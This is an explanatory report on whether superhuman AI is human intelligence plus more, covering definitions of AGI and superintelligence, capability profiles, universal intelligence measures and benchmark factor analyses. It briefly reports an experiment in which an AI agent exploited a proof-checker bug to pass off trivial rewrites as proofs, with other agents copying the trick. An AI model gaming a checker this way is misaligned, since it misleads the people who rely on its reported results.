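# Is Superhuman Intelligence Human Intelligence Plus More? How to Predict What Advanced AI Will Do

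## What is being claimed when AI is called superhuman

A superhuman AI system is one that outperforms people, either at one task or across most of what people use their minds for. Systems of the first sort have existed for decades. Calculators beat everybody at arithmetic, and chess programs beat the best human players. The second sort is still a forecast. Researchers usually call it *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) or just *superintelligence*, and rank it above *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that does roughly as well as an ordinary person across most mental work. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the coming decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). That makes it somewhat urgent to work out how a still more capable system would behave.

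People often make two inferences about such a system. One is that it will be smarter than us, so it will want to survive as we do. The other is that it will be smarter than us, so it will be too wise to do something foolish, such as wrecking the world for a trivial goal. The first tends to alarm people and the second to reassure them, but both assume that superhuman intelligence includes all of human intelligence and adds to it. This report calls that assumption the *superset claim*. If it holds without restriction, the machine has everything a human mind contains, including the will to live and common sense.

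### Abilities, methods and motives

The superset claim can be about abilities (the machine can do whatever people can do), methods (it does these things the way people do), or motives (it wants what people want). People who say "it has everything we have, and more" rarely specify which they mean, and they often use evidence about abilities to support conclusions about motives.

Two systems can have the same ability and use different methods. A calculator gets the same sums as a careful bookkeeper, but by switching circuits. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) discuss image classifiers, programs that learn to label pictures. Classifiers identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions, yet researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas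 and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the classifiers were responding, quite consistently, to real features of the altered pictures that people can't see, whereas some critics took the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. So even when classifiers agreed with people about ordinary photographs, they were using a different procedure, and the altered pictures revealed the difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system *outwardly familiar* if it acts as people do and *inwardly familiar* if the same mechanisms produce the behaviour. A language model that has learned from human writing may well use methods closer to human ones than an image classifier does, but matching answers alone cannot establish that.

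Using the same method does not imply having the same motives. A pupil and a program can do long division by exactly the same steps, but the pupil wants to pass the exam or go outside, and the program has no counterpart to either wish. Even among people, two lawyers with the same training can read the same case law in the same way and argue opposite sides because different clients pay them.

A superhuman system might still pick up something like a wish to survive from its training, or it might avoid shutdown because shutdown would get in the way of another goal. Whether either happens depends on how its makers built it and what it pursues, and we can't infer those things from the word "superhuman".

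The inference about wisdom has a further problem, since "foolish" has two meanings. It can mean incompetent, like a chess player who leaves the queen undefended, and greater ability does make that sort of folly rarer. It can also mean pursuing something that is not worth having. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference. AI agents (systems that choose actions over time to bring about some outcome) had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick on other unsolved problems, while some objected, pointed out the cheating and staged a boycott. To a mathematician the trick is pointless, because the conjecture remains unproved. But finding it took skill, and it was foolish only by the standards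 of someone who wanted the theorem, so greater skill would have led to better tricks just as readily as to better proofs.

### Four definitions

The classic definition of a superhuman machine comes from I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its usual term. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

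Genewein and colleagues are more specific. They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already outdo people in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. They define ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that well-organised people from the entire human population could hypothetically manage, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat such a group, perhaps ten times faster or more.

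The date in that thought experiment matters because, without it, the human group could spend its first years building an ASI and then hand it the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI only when a large group of people working alongside it would add virtually nothing to its results. They set this test aside because it puts the bar higher, possibly much higher, and makes it easy to forget that people would still have to use the system to get outputs that people find worthwhile.

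These definitions differ in how much of the superset claim they build in. One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Good's definition requires dominance over every individual person in every intellectual activity. Bostrom's superintelligence and DeepMind's ASI come close, but "virtually all" leaves room for exceptions, and neither definition limits how much the exceptions may matter in practice. DeepMind's AGI does not require dominance, since a system could qualify while doing worse than an ordinary person on a sizeable minority of tasks.

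For an ultraintelligent machine, then, the claim about abilities is true by definition, and for an ASI it is very nearly so. But if a company announces a superhuman system, only measurement can show whether the system meets the definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will. They reject a single scale of intelligence, and they expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to people, because the underlying architecture is so unlike a brain. This prediction is based on the systems' design rather than on measurement, so future systems could refute it. If it is right, machines could become enormously powerful without any of them meeting Bostrom's definition.

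All four definitions concern performance, and none mentions methods or motives. Good's next step assumes a motive without stating it. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His definition does imply that the machine could design better ones, but an explosion also requires that the machine or the people who run it want better machines and go on wanting them. Genewein and colleagues treat goals as a separate question from capability. They think it theoretically possible to have an *oracle*, a system that answers questions at a superintelligent level and pursues no goals of its own, although they also expect economic pressure to push developers towards systems that act autonomously.

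### Profiles, teams and the machine that codes worse than the coder

A *capability profile* is a list of how well a person or system does on each of many kinds of task. Comparing profiles instead of single verdicts makes it much easier to see what "smarter than us" does and does not imply. A small worked example comes from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI. In its simplest version there are two productive skills, coding and writing. A coder has the profile (9, 1), meaning 9 at coding and 1 at writing. A writer has (1, 9). The model combines the two numbers into a score called *competence*, which is their harmonic mean:

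competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the weaker skill, on the reasoning that the weaker skill limits a job that needs both. The coder scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, well below the ordinary average of 5, and the writer also scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has average skills of (5, 5) and so scores 5, although nobody on it scores above 1.8 alone. Imas and colleagues call this gain *mosaic intelligence*.

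Under the same formula, a machine with the profile (6, 6) scores 6, more than three times either specialist's score and more than the balanced team's. On a pure coding job, however, the coder beats it 9 to 6, so the machine is superhuman on the combined score but not at coding. Someone who hears that it is "smarter than any person" and concludes that it must code better than any person is making the superset inference about abilities, which is wrong here. The machine beats both specialists on both skills only when it scores above 9 on each. Imas and colleagues call a machine beyond that point *supercompetent*.

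An AI can also beat every individual without beating every mixture of individuals. In the example, a machine at (4, 4) scores 4, which is higher than any single person but lower than the balanced team. Imas and colleagues therefore define a *capability envelope*, the set of all average profiles that some mix of people could reach. If each person is a point on a chart, the envelope is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points (the convex hull). They reserve "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates the whole envelope. Mixing people can't raise the best score on a single skill, because a team's average coding skill can't exceed that of its best coder. Mixing matters when a task draws on several skills together, as most paid work does.

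The machine at (6, 6) doesn't fit the labels neatly. In the worked example, with coordination at the human average, it would count as "minimal AGI" because it beats the average person's competence without passing 9. In the general model, minimal AGI has to lie inside the human envelope, and (6, 6) lies outside it because its two skills add up to 12, while no mix of these people adds up to more than 10. It does not dominate the envelope either. Many real systems may be like this, better overall than any mix of people but worse than a specialist at the specialist's own job.

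Whether the machine at (6, 6) beats the team depends on an assumption about how the team divides its work. The 5 comes from averaging everyone's skills, as though coders did half the writing. Imas and colleagues also set out a version of the model in which a firm assigns each worker's time to tasks in the best possible way. Then the coders only code and the writers only write, while each machine has to divide its time between the two. The table applies both rules to a few profiles. It leaves out costs and the effects of team size, and the figures in the last two columns are comparable only within a column.

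| Who does the work | Coding, writing | Competence, averaging skills | Output per worker, assigning tasks optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 9, 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Half coders, half writers | 5, 5 (average) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Machine | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Machine | 6, 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Machine | 20, 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 10, 10 | 10 | 5 |

With optimal assignment, the team easily beats the machine at (6, 6). A machine with equal skills matches the team only when both skills reach 9, which is also the level of each specialist in their own trade. The machine at (20, 1) codes more than twice as well as the best human coder but barely outscores that coder under either rule, because it writes just as badly.

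Dominance also depends on which skills are on the list. The full model has a third skill, coordination, which governs how well output holds up as a firm grows. The example includes human coordinators who score only 1 at both coding and writing, the lowest of anyone, but 0.97 at coordination, compared with 0.75 for the specialists. In one scenario, Imas and colleagues raise the machine to (12, 12) and leave its coordination at the human average of about 0.78. The machine then beats every person at coding and writing, but the coordinators keep their jobs and earn more than the specialists, 0.48 against 0.39 in the model's units, because they make large numbers of machines more productive. The numbers are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. Whatever the numbers, a machine can dominate people on every measured skill and still be worse than some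 of them at a skill nobody measured.

Someone trying to predict the behaviour of a supposedly superhuman system would start by asking which tasks the claim covers and whether the comparison is with the median person, the best specialist or the best team. They would then look at how well the system actually does on each task, and work out whether it pursues outcomes at all or only adds to what its users can do. If it does pursue outcomes, they would ask what its training and goals would lead it to want. They would then have a definite guess about its motives, which they could test against its behaviour.

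## Deciding whether one scale can rank people and machines

Checking a system task by task is slow, and much talk about superhuman AI skips it by putting everyone on a single scale: mouse, chimpanzee, ordinary person, genius, machine. If intelligence worked that way, we could infer a lot about a machine from its being higher on the scale. Temperature works that way because any two objects can be ordered by it, every decent thermometer gives the same order, and the order predicts, before anyone checks, which way heat will flow when the objects touch. A single scale of intelligence would likewise have to order any two minds, give the same order no matter who built it, and help predict performance on tasks that nobody had tested.

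A single scale must reduce a capability profile, meaning a person's or machine's scores on different tasks, to one number. The simplest way to do this is to multiply each score by a weight for that task and add up the results. So most of the argument over a single scale is about whether anyone can choose the weights without being arbitrary.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt to find weights that owe nothing to human tastes comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition, on which intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

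Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be anything that takes in information and picks actions, including a person at a keyboard. An environment, μ, is a rule that sets the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. One of the paper's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing "one" every time wins half the rounds, and either of the other guesses wins a quarter of them. If the coins are biased, another guess may be best, and a player can discover this by keeping count of the results.

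V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Even this term involves a choice, because agents collect their rewards at different times. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters compared with late reward. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one answer for all cases by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own built-in balance between early and late reward.

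The set E contains every environment of this kind that is computable, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight, and K determines which ones count for more.

K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long, irregular string of ones and zeros has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

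The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it implicitly. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the evidence equally well, and people reject 58 only because its rule is more complicated.

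Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue does badly in the rest. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and picks the best of them nine times out of ten, ranks higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. The human brain is quite specialised for handling information from human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning programs would not be far behind. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. At every step it considers all the environments consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter still think in these terms. The report by Genewein and colleagues, which they co-wrote, treats machine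 intelligence as a continuum with Universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, at the far end.

Nobody can compute the score. To be certain of K for an environment, someone would have to know what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that need more time. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments and replacing K with a related quantity that also counts how long a program takes to run. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took up the problem and acknowledged that getting from the definition to a practical test is "not straightforward". The need to estimate the score is by itself a limited objection, because a definition can be sound even if tests only approximate it.

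### How the choice of weights changes the winner

The more serious difficulty is that K depends on the choice of computer. "The shortest program" means the shortest on a particular *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a program that is short on one reference machine may be longer on another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for a very long string, but K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a shift of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

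That can affect a ranking even with two tasks. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, and system B scores 0.5 on both.

| Weights on the two tasks | A's total | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |
| 3/7 and 4/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |

Neither system changes between the first row and the last, but a one-bit difference in K is enough to reverse their ranking. If these were the only two environments, a reference machine that described the first task in one bit fewer than the second would give the first task twice the weight, and A would lead by 0.67 to 0.50. On a machine that described the second task in one bit fewer than the first, B would lead by 0.50 to 0.43.

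Legg and Hutter knew about this and expected the effect to be minor when comparing highly capable systems on simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large it can be. Using a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, the paper proves that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing at all, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI can also score near zero. The construction can, for example, give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

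Nobody would pick those weights in good faith, and Leike and Hutter say that machines like the ones in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has a rule for recognising the natural ones. An earlier attempt to identify them by how easily reference machines can imitate one another failed. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is a strong result against the claim that the formula has found the one true ranking, but much weaker evidence against any particular ranking, because it doesn't show that switching between two sensible reference machines would change whether a person outranks a thermostat.

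The preference for simplicity can be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and does not by itself show that performance in simple environments matters more. A hospital takes far more bits to describe than a coin game, so the formula gives it almost no weight.

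System X has a higher total score than system Y under every positive weighting of the tasks exactly when X dominates Y, meaning that X never scores lower on a task and scores higher on at least one. If Y is better on even one task, putting nearly all the weight on that task gives Y the higher total. So the claim that one system's abilities are a superset of another's is much stronger than the claim that it is higher on the scale, because the superset claim requires a higher total under every weighting instead of just one.

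A machine can be clearly more capable than a person overall and still be worse at a particular task. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on ninety-nine tasks and 0.4 on the hundredth, while a person scores 0.1 on the ninety-nine and 0.5 on the hundredth. The person leads overall only if the hundredth task carries more than eight-ninths of the total weight, which hardly anyone would defend. It is reasonable to call the machine more capable overall, but a mistake to infer from this that it can do the hundredth task as well as the person can.

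Leike and Hutter also proved that no system dominates another over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For each of the first twelve, a player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth, a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but this time a yes gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that rewards one choice and punishes the other, so each agent wins somewhere. A claim that a machine has all of our abilities and more therefore needs a list of tasks, such as everything people do for pay. Without a list, the claim is false of every machine, and of every person compared with any other.

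### Ladders and strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thinks the idea of ranking intelligence is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) he compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which ran from fish up through reptiles and mammals to humans. Biologists gave up that ladder. Every species alive today comes from about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so a cockroach is as evolved as a person. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, and points out that no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

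The animal examples show that nobody has a ready-made scale, but Kelly's conclusion goes too far. He himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This denies the superset claim about abilities, which he could not do if the claim were meaningless. His better argument is that the claim is false, which requires evidence about what machines can be built to do.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended "intelligence" in 2025 as a useful rough term, and there are good reasons to use it that way. "Healthy" is also useful without an exact scale. Doctors have no principled way to say whether a man with asthma is healthier than a woman with a bad knee, yet everyone agrees that both are healthier than a patient in intensive care. A rough word like this works when the gap is so wide that every sensible way of weighting the factors gives the same ranking. It becomes unreliable when the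 gap is small or when the things being compared have very different strengths.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI systems are likely to have very different strengths from ours. They call human-like patterns of ability *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to show *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people don't recognise, sometimes within a single subject. They define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, but they disagree with them about how much weight to give different environments.

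"Is Superhuman Intelligence Human Intelligence Plus More?" argues that building a scale would require dividing mental work into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, but Model Y, which is about as plausible, could give a very different number. There is also no agreed way to count the tasks. Vision, for example, could count as one task or a thousand. Leaving it out would ignore a large part of what human brains do, but it is far from clear that seeing and solving verbal puzzles draw on the same ability.

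People are also a poor standard of generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that human plans fail almost at once in the deep sea, the middle of the sky or interstellar space. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Judging a chess program by its inability to find city hall may be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how poorly we echolocate.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre mistake on a simple task is not enough to show that a system lacks general ability, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, is not enough to show that a system has it. But their argument establishes only that several scales are equally defensible. How much those scales would disagree in practice depends on how strongly abilities correlate, which has to be measured. They acknowledge that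 the weaker the correlations are, the more information a single number loses.

### Skill, learning and the chess champion

Another complication is that a score can measure either what a system does now or how fast it learns. This distinction is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure must account for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from anything it had met.

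Suppose one program reaches 90 per cent on a new game after a million practice rounds, and another reaches 80 per cent after a hundred. The first has more skill, but the second is the better learner. With enough computing power and practice data, even a poor learner can become highly skilled, so a high score alone doesn't predict how a system will cope with something unfamiliar. People show a smaller version of this difference. An adult outperforms a child on most things, but the child may pick up a new language faster. Psychologists distinguish *crystallised intelligence*, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from *fluid intelligence*, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see this distinction as another reason why no single scale will work, since nobody can say how much of one equals a given amount of the other.

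Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency over a range of tasks removes one source of confusion, but a ranking still depends on which tasks we include and how we weight them. A system that learns games quickly may learn languages slowly.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also prefer to judge intelligence by learning rather than skill, but they object to calling any intelligence general. They argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and handling objects, which turned out to be hard for computers. Chess had no survival value and is easy for computers. Writing a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not especially difficult, so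 on their account he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

LeCun had made this case before the paper appeared, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered it on X in December 2025. He said LeCun had confused *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and nobody claims that people have it. Hassabis considers brains general in the sense that, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable, as an idealised computer could.

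Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough time, memory or attention. They doubt that brains are general even in the idealised sense, but argue that even if they are, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A person with unlimited paper could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand, and in that sense can do whatever the program does. But a billion instructions at one per second take about 32 years, which is far too long for a chess game. The idealised sense also puts every fully programmable computer on the same level, so it is useless for ranking. Predicting what a machine will do in a given time requires taking limits on time and memory into account.

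Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as the capacity to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by the speed of learning. Although they emphasise specialisation, they still claim that machines could learn to do everything people can do, and more. They reject the idea that one undivided system would get there by being good at everything at once. They also leave open which tasks count as useful, so their definition still depends on how tasks are weighted.

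### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Some critics think mathematics has already settled this question. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. A method that does better on some problems does worse by the same total amount on the others. A similar result holds for methods that learn to predict.

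If all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, every method of predicting the third digit from the first two is right four times out of eight. This is because after any two digits, the third is equally often a 0 and a 1. For example, a method that always predicts that the second digit will repeat does as well as one that always predicts that it will change.

Now suppose the world has some regularity, so that 000 and 111 each turn up 40 per cent of the time and the other six sequences share the remaining 20 per cent. Predicting a repeat is then right about 87 per cent of the time, and predicting a change about 13 per cent. The theorem doesn't apply here because the problems no longer count equally.

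The real world resembles the second case. Objects persist, and methods that worked yesterday usually work today. Problems drawn at random from all possible problems would mostly be noise, with nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter answered the objection by pointing out that their measure doesn't weight environments equally, so neither the theorem nor its standard variants apply to it. The theorem does establish that no method is better in the abstract, and that any advantage comes from a match between the method and the problems it meets. It leaves open whether one machine could be better suited than people to every problem people care about.

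Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, and the argument has some force there. Their case that specialists beat generalists rests on a different argument, that a system with a fixed amount of energy or computing power will do better using all of it on one task than spreading it over many. They also cite evidence that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse when the tasks conflict, although they accept that it can help when the tasks have something in common. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by separate AIs.

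This argument works for two systems with the same budget, but a machine and a person don't have the same budget. Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of computing power to spread over a hundred tasks, a human specialist has the equivalent of 5 units, all devoted to one task, and a unit does equal work in both. The machine spends 10 units on each task and beats every human specialist. It would lose on any one task to a machine that spent all 1,000 units there, but it would still beat the humans. Kelly's engineering maxim that a Swiss-army-knife mind can't outperform specialised ones has the same weakness.

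*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a long blog post replying to Kelly, focuses on why people have the limits they do. It disputes Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence may already be near the maximum, and a related argument by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that mental abilities are like linked sliders, where raising one tends to lower another. The post gives causes for human limits that are unrelated to thinking as such. Larger brains would need more energy, give off more heat and fit less easily through the birth canal. Brain cells in the cortex are already close to the size below which they start firing at random. Signals travel slowly between distant regions. Evolution also selected people for getting on with one another, so a good part of our mental effort goes into social life, which is often a poor use of it for predicting and influencing the physical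 world.

A machine has none of those constraints. Its designers can add hardware and let it switch between modes of thinking, so that a mode good for invention but bad for memory runs only when invention is needed. Hoel's sliders are also hard to reconcile with the fact that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

The post makes a strong case that the limits of human brains are not the limits of intelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular machine escapes trade-offs. Machines run short of memory, energy and training data, and the post accepts that they will have limits too. It expects those limits to lie far beyond ours, for reasons that are plausible but not conclusive. Whether that holds for a particular machine depends on what its makers build and how much they spend on it, which can't be worked out from the theorem or the shape of the human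 pelvis.

### Why an uneven system can still be dangerous

A machine can rank low on an averaged scale of intelligence and still be very powerful at the tasks that decide a particular outcome. Some readers overlook this when they take the case against a single scale as reassurance that, because intelligence has many dimensions, machines may never surpass us in a way that matters.

Suppose two systems are tested on finding software flaws, writing convincing emails and folding laundry. The first succeeds 99, 95 and 5 per cent of the time, and the second succeeds 70 per cent of the time at each task. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, 0.70 to 0.66. But if breaking into a company's network takes one software flaw and one convincing email, and the two steps are independent, the first system succeeds about 94 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent. The company's security team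 should worry more about the lower-ranked system, because being bad at laundry doesn't make it less able to break in.

The blog post argues against Kelly that a dangerous system needs only enough advantage over human defences in the skills that matter for predicting and changing the world, and that the list of those skills may be fairly short. The system does not need to have unlimited intelligence, be completely general or think like a person. Kelly's own catalogue of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn, even though he rejects a single scale of intelligence throughout.

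A single weakness can sometimes keep a system from succeeding. Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. He argues that no amount of reasoning over the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because finding out requires a great many slow experiments, most of which will give contradictory results. The blog post concedes that obtaining and using physical materials might be the main limit on a young AI trying to improve itself. A missing skill holds a system back if the task requires it and no one else can supply it. In a firm or a criminal gang, other people or machines often can.

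Unevenness also makes a powerful system harder to recognise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that *savant systems*, AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others, could become formidable without ever behaving just like a person. Many people expect a machine that behaves just like a person to arrive before superintelligence, so they treat its arrival as the warning sign. They might see a system miscount the letters in a word and conclude that there is nothing yet to worry about.

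## Comparing a machine's abilities with people's, task by task

A single score leaves out more when abilities are less closely correlated. Psychologists have measured these correlations in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, so people who beat the average on one test tend to beat it on the others. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, underlies this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found the same correlations across many sets of tests and populations, that versions of *g* calculated from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and that *g* predicts job performance,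 education and health.

*Principal component analysis* is the standard way to measure how much the scores have in common. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each test.

1. Convert every column to standard scores by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Someone at the average gets 0, and someone one standard deviation above it gets 1. Each test now has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K.
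2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads people out as much as possible, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance divided by K is the share of all the variation that it captures.
4. Find the weighted sum that spreads people out most while having no correlation with the first component. Carry on until there are as many components as tests.
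5. Shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real correlations, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. Keep a component only if it is bigger than 95% of its counterparts from the shuffled tables.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share has a simple formula:

share = r + (1 − r) / K

Three tests that all correlate at 0.5 give about 67%. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give 46%, which is within the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives as the usual human range. A short list of tests gives a bigger share than a long one with the same correlations, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

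Even 67% leaves out a lot. In the three-test example the weights are equal, so a person with standard scores of 2, 0 and −2 gets a component score of zero. A person who is average on all three tests gets the same score, even though the first person is far above average on one test and far below on another.

Psychologists also disagree about what the factor is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped. On that view *g* is a useful summary, like a price index, and nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

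### The same analysis on AI models

For AI, the rows of the table are models and the columns are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones.

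Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captures about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is only slightly stronger than what the shuffled tables produce. Skill at operating computers raises a model's score on it, while skill at video and very hard mathematics lowers it. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

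Other samples give a larger first component. Krakauer collected scores for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science, and found that one component captured 90% of the variance. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) had found about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75% using a closely related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

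| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Largest component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies, summarised by Krakauer | People | Many sets | 40–60% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

On these numbers, AI models look at least as "general" as people, in the psychologist's sense. But the factor seems to weaken over time. Krakauer compared models released around the same time. The first component captured 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Among four models released after that, it captured only 64% on a four-benchmark version.

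His explanation is that in the first period every company took much the same approach, training a bigger network on more text, so models got better at everything together. Later, some companies built models that reason at length before answering, while others focused on code or tool use. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. No second component in his tests was larger than the shuffled tables could produce, and the last period had too few models to test.

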